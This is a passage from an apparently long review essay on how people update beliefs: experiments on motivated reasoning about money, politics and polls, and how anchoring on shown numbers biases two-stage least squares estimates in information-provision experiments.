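Barron avoided this by making the good news purely financial. In London and Berlin, 222 participants tried to work out which of two urns a computer was drawing from. One held five blue balls and three red, and the other three blue and five red. Participants knew the starting probability of each urn, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths, and reported a new probability after each of five draws. In two of the three groups, participants received £10 if the computer was drawing from the mostly blue urn and £0.10 if it wasn't, so every blue ball was good news. The third group received £0.10 either way.

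Participants with £10 at stake had a reason to misreport. They also earned money for accuracy, so they could insure against losing the £10 by understating the probability of the blue urn. Barron measured this tendency by asking each participant about events with known probabilities, and corrected their other answers accordingly.

The analysis uses a version of Grether's rule with separate exponents for good and bad news, where 1 is the Bayesian value. In one of the £10 groups, the exponents were 1.02 for good news and 1.12 for bad. In the other, they were 1.14 and 1.11. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the p-values imply that the exponent for good news is unlikely to exceed the one for bad news by much more than 0.2. Barron also found no sizeable subgroup of optimists whose bias might have been cancelled out in the average by an equal number of pessimists.

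The wider literature is divided. Barron counts three economics papers in which people respond more to good news, three in which they respond more to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, that find no such difference. Most psychologists who study the question report that people respond more to good news, though Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of those studies have flawed methods. Barron considers whether the disagreement could come from differences in the number of possible outcomes, in people's starting beliefs or in how vague those beliefs are. None of these explains it, because experiments that are alike in these respects still reach different results.

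### A message with nothing to learn from

Most of these experiments look for a small difference between two large responses. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) removed the large responses by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source.

In one question, American participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, and had to guess the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to have come from True News.

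Let p be the probability of True News before the message. True News says "greater" if the answer is above the guess, which by the participant's own account has a probability of one half. Fake News says "greater" if the answer is below the guess, which also has a probability of one half. So:

P(True News | "greater") = p × ½ / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

The same holds for "less". Someone who follows Grether's rule may arrive at a figure other than p, but will arrive at the same figure after both messages. Numerical anchoring can't produce a difference either, because the only number in the message is the participant's own guess.

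Thaler found that 987 people who passed attention checks rated messages that suited their preferred party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, including crime, gun laws and racial discrimination, and was larger among stronger partisans. People also trusted messages more when told they had outscored other participants. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people believed welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

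The average rating was about 57%, so the ratings were roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. By my calculation, participants treated a message's welcomeness as if it were a real clue that is right about 55% of the time. That is a weak clue, but people see a lot of political news, so its effect could add up.

Perceived bias could still explain the result if participants misunderstood what Fake News was. If a Democrat thinks Fake News always sends the message Republicans would like, she should be certain that a pro-Democratic message comes from True News and see only a one-third chance that a pro-Republican one does. Thaler tested this with half of the participants, who could revise their guesses after reading the message. A participant with this misunderstanding would learn more from a welcome message than from an unwelcome one she trusted equally. Participants did follow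 welcome messages more often, but the difference nearly vanished among messages they trusted equally. Thaler acknowledges that the data can't rule out this misunderstanding in a few participants.

### Trusting the news and believing it

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found much less bias when they measured beliefs about the facts themselves. Participants rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each rating, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, and later they rated all the statements again.

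In the first study, 501 participants knew that these signals were right two thirds of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%. In the second study, 1,004 participants estimated the signals' accuracy themselves, and the researchers used each person's estimate to calculate the Bayesian update.

Neither study found much political bias. In the second, people changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required after both welcome and unwelcome signals. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. This contradicts the popular theory that the study mainly tested, which holds that people who think more analytically are better at defending their party's beliefs, and so more biased.

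The second study could have missed some bias. If a participant lowers her estimate of the signals' accuracy because she has just seen an unwelcome signal, the calculation uses that lower estimate and so predicts a smaller change in her belief. Tappin and colleagues also point out that their statements were partisan but not about entrenched disputes such as gun control, which was one of Thaler's topics.

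The two experiments also measured different things, and people can dismiss a source while still learning from it. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Ziva Kunda gave people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than others did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. If Kunda had asked only what they thought of the research, she would have concluded that they had rejected it.

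For anchoring, the belief is what matters. People who complain about a forecast may still move toward it.

### Polls before an election

*Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns* (Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller 2022) is the closest political counterpart to the inflation surveys because, unlike the experiments above, it showed people a figure for the quantity in question.

Their model separates two reasons for ignoring a poll. A voter may think the poll is imprecise, or she may hold on to her old belief. The first is measured by ρ, the share of the poll's real sample size that she gives it credit for. The second is measured by d, the share of her earlier evidence that she carries forward to the next poll. If her earlier evidence is worth as many interviews as the new poll, her weight on the poll is:

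standardised weight = ρ / (d + ρ)

In the first experiment, 1,388 Americans learned about two invented parties. They saw 100 past results from similar districts, in which party A won either 50% or 67% of the vote on average. They then saw three polls of 1,000 voters each, in which party A's support either rose from 51% to 54% to 58% or fell from 58% to 54% to 51%. After each poll, they said what share of the vote they expected party A to win.

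Stoetzer and colleagues estimate ρ at about 0.11 and d at about 0.30. They report a standardised weight of about 0.75 and conclude that people gave polls more weight than they gave their prior beliefs. But their formula gives a weight of 0.11/0.41, or about 0.27.

It makes sense that people gave the first poll a weight of 0.75 in this experiment. The past results were so spread out that they were only as informative as about 120 interviews in the close race. A person who carries forward 30% of that evidence has the equivalent of 36 interviews. She counts the poll as 110, so she moves 110/146, or 75%, of the way to it. People relied on the polls because they had little else to go on, even though they gave the polls less weight per interview than their earlier evidence.

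The second experiment, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had 2,000 respondents and a race between a Democrat and a Republican. One of the two led by 51%, 54% and then 58%, in polls by either Fox News, which leans Republican, or MSNBC, which leans Democratic. The standardised weights were:

| Polls | Democrats, own candidate ahead | Democrats, own candidate behind | Republicans, either ahead |
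|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 0.41 | 0.13 | about 0.15 |
| MSNBC | 0.29 | 0.19 | about 0.15 |

Democrats gave welcome polls more weight than unwelcome ones, but Republicans weighted both equally. After seeing three Fox News polls with the Democrat ahead, Democrats expected the candidate to win 57% and Republicans expected 54%. Anchoring that is equally strong in everyone can't explain this gap, because both groups saw the same figures.

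For Democrats reading Fox News polls, ρ fell from 0.17 when their candidate was ahead to 0.09 when the candidate was behind, while d rose from 0.25 to 0.63. Most of the difference therefore came from holding on to old beliefs rather than from doubting the poll. If equally large polls keep arriving, the model implies that a voter's weight on each new one settles at 1 − d, regardless of ρ. That weight is 0.75 for the welcome polls and 0.37 for the unwelcome ones.

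Perceived bias may explain part of the pattern. A Democrat who thinks Fox News favours Republicans has good reason to believe its polls when they show a Democrat ahead and to discount them when they show a Republican ahead. If she also thinks MSNBC favours Democrats, she should be warier of its polls when they show a Democrat ahead, yet Democrats gave those polls more weight. This difference was smaller than the one for Fox, but it is better evidence of motivated reasoning because perceived bias would predict the opposite. Stoetzer and colleagues leave perceived bias for future work.

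### Does surprise matter more than party?

Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble* that people respond mainly to surprise. Four days before the 2024 presidential election, they asked Americans to estimate the probability that Donald Trump would win. They then told 268 people that the polling analyst Nate Silver's gut feeling was that Trump would win, and another 260 that the forecaster Allan Lichtman had predicted a win for Kamala Harris. Each group read that the prediction came from either Fox News or *The New York Times*, and then estimated the probability again.

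The researchers measured the change in log odds. For someone who started at 50%, the average changes would lead to these probabilities of a Trump win:

| Prediction and outlet | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trump wins, *New York Times* | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| Trump wins, Fox News | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| Harris wins, *New York Times* | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Harris wins, Fox News | 39.6% | 47.7% |

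Both parties moved further toward Trump when the *Times* reported that he would win. Democrats moved furthest of all when Fox News reported that he would lose. Bronnikov and colleagues take this as a sign that a prediction has more effect when it comes from an unexpected outlet. A Bayesian who thinks both outlets are biased would respond the same way. Neither idea explains why Republicans barely moved when Fox News reported that Harris would win. That looks more like resistance to bad news.

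The differences between outlets are not statistically significant, so the experiment offers only weak support for surprise. The researchers also point out that people whose first answers were further from the prediction moved more. But without a control group, we can't tell how far those people would have moved anyway.

### When motivation produces the same formula

Anchoring and motivated reasoning have made different predictions so far, but de Clippel and Zhang show that a person who balances accuracy against a belief she would prefer to hold can end up with a weighted average just like the anchored rule's.

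Squared distances give a simple version. For each possible outcome, let B be its Bayesian probability and A its probability under her preferred belief. She chooses a probability q for each outcome to make this sum, added up over all outcomes, as small as possible:

(q − B)² + λ × (q − A)²

The first part is the cost of being inaccurate and the second is the cost of giving up what she would like to believe. The number λ measures how much she cares about the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

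q = (B + λA) / (1 + λ) = τ × A + (1 − τ) × B, where τ = λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 2/3, τ is 0.4. If her preferred belief is that inflation will certainly be 2%, a forecast of 2% leaves her with exactly the same beliefs as our anchored respondent. This is why Vilfort and Zhang remark that τ in their rule could reflect motivation. We therefore can't tell why people moved from an estimate of τ based on one forecast.

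Changing the forecast does help. With r = 0.5 and a prior expectation of 6%, three respondents who agree after a forecast of 2% would give different answers after a forecast of 10%:

| What pulls her, with τ = 0.4 | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever number she sees | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| The number she sees, but only if it is good news | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| A fixed hope that inflation will be 2% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

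Each extra point in the forecast raises the third respondent's answer by 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian and 0.7 for someone who anchors on every number.

A researcher could also change what people want while keeping the number the same. For example, one randomly chosen group could receive a bonus if inflation is low, and another if it is high. Motivated reasoning predicts that the two groups will respond differently to the same forecast, while anchoring predicts no difference. As in Barron's experiment, the researcher would have to correct for people using their answers to hedge against losing the bonus.

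Another test is to pay people more for accuracy. A pleasant but wrong belief would then cost them more, so λ should fall, and τ with it. Higher pay should have less effect on a pull that people don't notice, and Tversky and Kahneman found that paying for accuracy did not weaken the effect of their wheel of fortune. This test is less clear-cut, because a reward might also make people think harder about the question and rely less on the number.

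### Estimating several biases at once

An analysis that allows for only one bias may attribute the effects of another bias to it, even if the experiment is well designed. Gonzalez-Fernandez studied how often this happens by estimating several biases together, using the experiment in which people judged the percentage of red balls in an urn.

The 88 participants did 30 tasks each. In half of the tasks, they earned one cent for every red ball in the urn, so red balls were good news. They reported their beliefs as bell-shaped curves from the beta family. Two numbers, a and b, define each curve, and its mean is a/(a + b). A Bayesian adds 1 to a for every red ball she sees and 1 to b for every blue one.

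Suppose a participant starts with a and b both equal to 3, then sees two blue balls followed by three red. Her a should rise to 6 and her b to 5, which gives a mean of 55%. If she counts each red ball as 1.5 balls and each blue one as half a ball, a becomes 7.5, b becomes 4 and the mean is 65%. She may do this because red balls earn her money, or because three reds in a row made her expect more. A researcher can separate these reasons by comparing urns where red balls earn money with urns where they don't, and draws that end in a streak with draws that don't.

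Gonzalez-Fernandez estimated eight versions of the model for each participant, each with a different set of biases. When one more type of bias was added, 29% of the people classified as optimists and 26% of the pessimists lost that label. Allowing for streaks caused the largest losses. Only 2% of the labels for base-rate neglect disappeared. A finding that someone responds more to good news can therefore depend on which other biases the model includes.

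Losing a label doesn't prove that the label was wrong, because estimates become less precise as terms are added to a model. The full model also tests many biases per person on only 30 tasks, so some will look significant by chance. The main pattern still held under a much stricter significance threshold.

The model has no term for anchoring on a number. Participants also could not have reported the spike of belief that the anchored rule predicts, because the on-screen tool didn't allow curves with two peaks.

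## What anchoring does to estimates of how beliefs affect behaviour

Many researchers run information experiments to find out what people do when their expectations change, for example whether households spend less or firms hire more. They give out information at random so that expectations change for reasons unrelated to other differences between people. If they only compared people who already held different expectations, they couldn't isolate the effect of those expectations, because someone who expects high inflation may also be poorer or gloomier than someone who doesn't.

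Researchers then use two-stage least squares. The first stage estimates how much the information changed people's reported expectations, and the second estimates how much their actions changed as a result. With two groups, the method comes down to a division:

effect of belief on action = difference in actions / difference in reported beliefs

If showing people a forecast lowers their expected inflation by 2 points and their spending by 1%, the estimated effect of expectations on spending is 0.5% per point. Anchoring can distort the 2-point figure, depending on whether people act on the anchored number or only report it.

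### When people report the number but don't believe it

Suppose a forecast lowers reported expectations by 4 points but real expectations by only 2, because people partly repeated what they had read. If each point of real belief changes spending by 0.5%, spending falls by 1%. The researcher divides 1 by 4 and gets 0.25, half the true effect. In general:

estimate = true effect × (real change in belief / reported change in belief)

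An active control group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose respondents have r = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, and anchoring affects only their answers. If one group sees a forecast of 2% and the other sees 4%, their real expectations differ by 1 point and their answers by 1.4 points. Their spending differs by 0.5%, so the estimated effect is 0.36% per point (0.5/1.4), while the true effect is 0.5%.

A researcher who knew what share of the reported change was real could correct the estimate by dividing it by that share. For the official statistics in Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia's American experiment, the share is 45% when estimated from the follow-up survey and about 94% when estimated from the placebo. An estimate of 0.25 would then mean a true effect of between 0.27 and 0.56.

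The numerator, the difference in spending between the two groups, is still correct. A central bank that only wants to know how announcing a forecast affects spending can use that difference and ignore what people said about inflation. The estimated effect of beliefs on spending also has the right sign, so the experiment can still show that beliefs matter, even if it understates how much.

The bias can go the other way if the "action" is also an answer to a survey question. For example, a recession forecast of 35% may also raise people's answers about their chance of losing their job. Anchoring then increases both the numerator and the denominator of the estimate. If it adds 1.5 points to the 1-point change in the action, the estimate in the first example becomes 2.5/4, or 0.63, which is above the true 0.5.

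### When people act on the anchored belief

Now suppose the forecast lowers people's actual expectations by the full 4 points, 2 from learning and 2 from anchoring. Spending falls by 2%, and dividing 2 by 4 gives the correct effect of 0.5 per point. The estimate is correct even though half of the change in expectations was unjustified, because the researcher is asking what people do when they expect lower inflation, and these people do expect it.

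Vilfort and Zhang study this second case. They assume that people act on the expectation they report, so their results don't show that an estimate is reliable when people merely repeat the number they were shown.

They also assume that actions depend on only one feature of a person's beliefs, usually the mean. Anchoring makes this harder to defend, even in an active design, because a forecast far from the prior expectation leaves an anchored person more uncertain than a closer one does. Our respondent, who initially expects 6%, has a variance of 2.16 after a forecast of 2% and 1.44 after a forecast of 4%. If she saves more when she is uncertain, comparing groups shown these two forecasts mixes the effect of expecting lower inflation with the effect of being less sure about it.

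The problem disappears for yes-or-no questions such as whether there will be a recession, because a single probability then describes the whole belief.

### A higher number should never lower the expectation

To interpret the estimate, researchers need to know which way the information moved each person's expectation. In a June 2024 draft, Vilfort and Zhang call the main condition "signal monotonicity", which means that showing someone a higher number never lowers her posterior expectation.

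With normal distributions, we can check the condition from the weight on the signal, which is how much the expectation rises when the forecast rises by one point. The weight is r for a Bayesian and r + τ × (1 − r) for an anchored respondent. Under Grether's rule, with exponents a and b, it is b × r / (b × r + a × (1 − r)). None of these weights can be negative.

Vilfort and Zhang prove the result for other distributions too in their online appendix. The proof assumes that people think high forecasts are relatively more likely when inflation is going to be high. A higher forecast then raises a Bayesian's odds of 5% inflation against 3%, or at least doesn't lower them. The same is true of any other pair of outcomes, so her whole belief shifts upward and its mean can't fall.

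The exponents in Grether's rule change how far the odds move but not their direction. The anchored expectation is an average of the Bayesian mean and the anchor's mean, so it can't fall if neither of them does. The anchor's mean rises with the signal if the anchor is the signal, and doesn't change if the anchor is the old belief, as in conservatism. Only an anchor whose mean moved in the opposite direction to the signal could violate the condition.

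Some people will violate this condition anyway. A respondent who adopts a forecast of 10% but dismisses one of 400% as absurd ends up with a lower expectation after seeing the higher number. The condition can also fail when the number describes something other than what the question asks about. Vilfort and Zhang cite the unemployment rate in Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber's inflation experiment, since people may disagree about how unemployment and inflation are related.

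### A number that matches the old belief should change nothing

In a passive design, the control group sees no number, so researchers need to know which number would have the same effect as seeing none. Under the condition termed "control-group stability" in the 2024 draft, someone who sees a number equal to her prior expectation should end up with the same expectation as if she had seen nothing.

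The anchored rule satisfies this condition if people in the control group keep their prior expectations. Suppose our respondent expects 6% and the forecast is also 6%. The Bayesian part of her belief has a mean of r × 6 + (1 − r) × 6 = 6%, and the anchor is 6%, so their average is 6% whatever τ is. She may become more certain, but the condition concerns only her expectation.

The condition can fail if people in the control group look for information themselves. Suppose our respondent would move from 6% to 4% after seeing a 2% forecast. Without the forecast, she would have looked up the inflation figures and settled on 3%. The forecast then leaves her expectation one percentage point higher than it would have been, even though the forecast was well below her initial belief. Vilfort and Zhang allow for some searching, as long as it has a smaller effect than the information itself.

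### Whose behaviour counts in the estimate

People differ in how strongly they act on their beliefs, so a two-stage estimate is a weighted average of many effects. Some methods give certain people a negative weight, which means a stronger effect on those people makes the estimate smaller.

Suppose a forecast of 2% inflation moves half the sample from 6% to 4%, like our respondent, and the other half from 0% to 1%, like her neighbour. Each extra point of expected inflation raises spending by 0.1% in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The forecast therefore lowers spending by 0.2% in the first group and raises it by 0.5% in the second. On average, expectations fall by half a point and spending rises by 0.15%. Dividing the change in spending by the change in expectations gives an estimated effect of −0.3% per point, although the true effect is positive in both groups.

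Researchers can avoid this by taking account of which way each person should move. They can do so with the sign of the perception gap, or with the gap itself, which also gives more weight to people who started further from the signal:

| How the researcher uses the treatment | Her weight | His weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment alone | 2 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Treatment × sign of the gap | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
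| Treatment × gap | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Equal weights, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Published passive-control studies generally account for the gap or the prior, but two common versions still allow negative weights. One uses the treatment alone and the treatment multiplied by the gap, and the other replaces the gap with the prior expectation. Both fit a straight line to predict how far each person moves, and the line doesn't have to pass through zero when the gap is zero. Someone whose prior is close to the signal can therefore move up while the line predicts that she moves down, which gives her a negative weight.

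This can happen when people with high expectations are less sure of them, and so move further towards the signal. Vilfort and Zhang simulated such a population, with prior expectations spread evenly between 0 and 2 and a signal of 1. About 14% of people got negative weights in the estimate, mostly those who started just below the signal. Their beliefs also had relatively strong effects on their behaviour, so the estimate fell to 0.039, about half of the 0.077 that the two safer versions gave.

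Anchoring reduces this problem if it changes the beliefs people act on, because it makes people's responses to the number more alike. If everyone in the simulation also had an anchoring weight of 0.4, the share with negative weights would fall from 14% to about 4%. If everyone adopted the signal outright, nobody would have a negative weight.

### Two experiments, analysed again

Vilfort and Zhang tried all four passive-control versions on data from two published experiments. In the first, by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, some firms learned that professional forecasters expected GDP growth of 4%. The outcomes were the differences between what firms had planned and what they did over six months. The second, by Jäger and colleagues, was a wage experiment with German workers, and the outcome was how likely the workers were to negotiate for a raise.

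The table shows the size of the estimates from the two safer versions, with the estimates from the versions that allow negative weights set to 100%:

| Outcome | Treatment × sign of the gap | Treatment × gap |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' prices | 50% | 67% |
| Firms' employment | 60% | 50% |
| Firms' advertising budgets | about 33% | about 33% |
| Workers' plans to negotiate | 130–140% | about 100% |

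For advertising, the effect was statistically significant in the versions that allow negative weights but not in the safer ones. The evidence that the methods differ is weaker for prices and employment, where the largest difference for each has a p-value of about 0.08.

Negative weights are a plausible explanation for the firms' results. Firms that expected higher growth were much less certain (a correlation of 0.78), the same pattern that caused the problem in the simulation. But nobody can observe what a firm in the treatment group would have believed without the forecast, so Vilfort and Zhang can't confirm that any firm had a negative weight. The forecast may also have made firms more certain, which could affect their decisions separately from how much growth they expected.

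Multiplying the treatment by the gap gave about the same estimate as the versions that allow negative weights, so those weights probably didn't matter for the workers. Using only the sign of the gap gave a larger estimate, but the difference wasn't significant. The other versions give extra weight to workers who badly misjudged their prospects elsewhere, and these workers may respond less. Vilfort and Zhang's draft suggests this is because people who care about outside wages tend to inform themselves, so those who are furthest wrong often care least.

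### Giving everyone the same weight

*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) starts from the idea that people learn about the things that affect their decisions. A homeowner who is thinking about refinancing, for example, has a good reason to learn about house prices. She will act on her expectations, but she will hardly change them when a researcher shows her a forecast. Two-stage estimates weight people by how much their beliefs move, so they give her little weight and understate the average effect of beliefs on behaviour.

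Balla-Elliott instead compares people who respond to information in the same way. In an active design, a respondent who moves from 6% to 3% after seeing a 2% forecast has closed three quarters of the gap. The researcher groups her with others who closed about the same share, some of whom saw a higher forecast. Among group members with the same prior expectation, beliefs differ only because people were randomly shown different forecasts, so the researcher can estimate the effect of belief within the group. Averaging across the groups counts everyone equally except people whose beliefs didn't move, who have to be left out.

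Passive designs need stronger assumptions because researchers can't observe how the control group would have responded to the signal. Researchers can rank people by their prior uncertainty, assuming that everyone considers the signal equally accurate, or predict their responses from other characteristics. Experiments that record the same person's behaviour before and after the information need no assumption about how people update. In these experiments, researchers use people whose beliefs didn't change to measure how much answers drift anyway.

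In the June 2025 version of the paper, equal weighting gave larger estimates in five of six published studies. (The units differ from row to row.)

| Belief and behaviour | Standard estimate | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings by field, and choice of college major (Wiswall and Zafar) | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| House prices, and investment in housing (Armona, Fuster and Zafar) | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Gender wage gap, and support for equality policies (Settele) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
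| Recession, and own risk of unemployment (Roth, Settele and Wohlfart) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GDP growth, and firms' employment (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| Others' turnout at a protest, and one's own (Cantoni and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 0.87 for college majors has a standard error of 0.33, and the small increase for unemployment risk could easily be due to chance. The protest study, where the estimate fell, relied on predicting how people would respond.

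Both re-analyses use Kumar and colleagues' employment data. Vilfort and Zhang's safer versions made the effect smaller than the comparison estimates, while Balla-Elliott's method made it nearly four times as large. The estimate depends heavily on which firms the researcher weights most.

Equal weighting still works if anchoring changes the beliefs people act on, because an anchored respondent also closes a fixed share of any gap. In passive designs, ranking people by uncertainty can put them in the wrong groups unless τ is the same for everybody.

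Anchoring is a bigger problem when it affects only what people say. Balla-Elliott finds that people who change their answers least usually act most strongly on their beliefs, and explains this by saying that they had already informed themselves. The same pattern could arise if some people just copy the forecast they are shown. Suppose two people both lower their actual inflation expectations by 1 point and their spending by 0.5%. One reports the 1-point change, while the other copies the forecast and reports a 4-point change. The measured effects on spending are 0.5% and 0.125% per point, so the person who copied seems to care less about inflation.

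This explanation works only if some people copy much more than others. If everyone's answers had the same anchoring weight of 0.2, the estimate would be 36% of the true effect for people with an r of 0.1 and 95% for people with an r of 0.8. The estimate would then understate the effect most for the people who changed their answers least, so the true pattern would be even stronger than the one Balla-Elliott found.

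In an active design, researchers could compare people who answered with exactly the number they saw with people who stopped just short of it. If informed people simply update less, the effect on behaviour should change gradually as people close more of the gap between their prior belief and the number. A sudden drop in the effect among those who matched the number would suggest that many of them had only copied it.

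### Did people spend differently?

Behaviour is better evidence of a changed belief than a second survey answer. Coibion and colleagues could observe spending because many households in their inflation experiment scanned their purchases for Nielsen, which ran the survey. Households also reported their spending on a wide range of goods and services in follow-up surveys.

Households spent more per month over the next six months if the information had raised their inflation expectations. Both the scanned purchases and the survey answers showed this increase. Coibion and colleagues consider this increase consistent with people buying sooner when they expect prices to rise. The effect was strongest among people with more income and education. But people whose inflation expectations rose also tended to buy fewer cars, houses and other expensive items.

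The spending results suggest that at least some people's beliefs changed, because someone who merely repeated a number to finish the survey or please the interviewer would have no reason to change what she bought afterwards. The results don't show whether people learned from the information or were drawn to the number, since a person who believes an anchored figure will act on it too.

Timing makes it harder to estimate how strongly people acted on their beliefs. In this experiment, the effect on expectations had disappeared after six months. If a change in belief shrinks steadily to nothing over six months, its average size is half its initial size. A researcher who divided the average change in spending by the initial change in belief would get half the true effect, even if nobody had anchored.

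The placebo group, who read about population growth, could help show whether anchoring affects behaviour. If their spending changed in line with their lower inflation expectations, the number had probably affected more than their answers. But the placebo moved average expectations less than a quarter as far as the Federal Reserve's inflation target did, so any effect on spending would probably be hard to detect.
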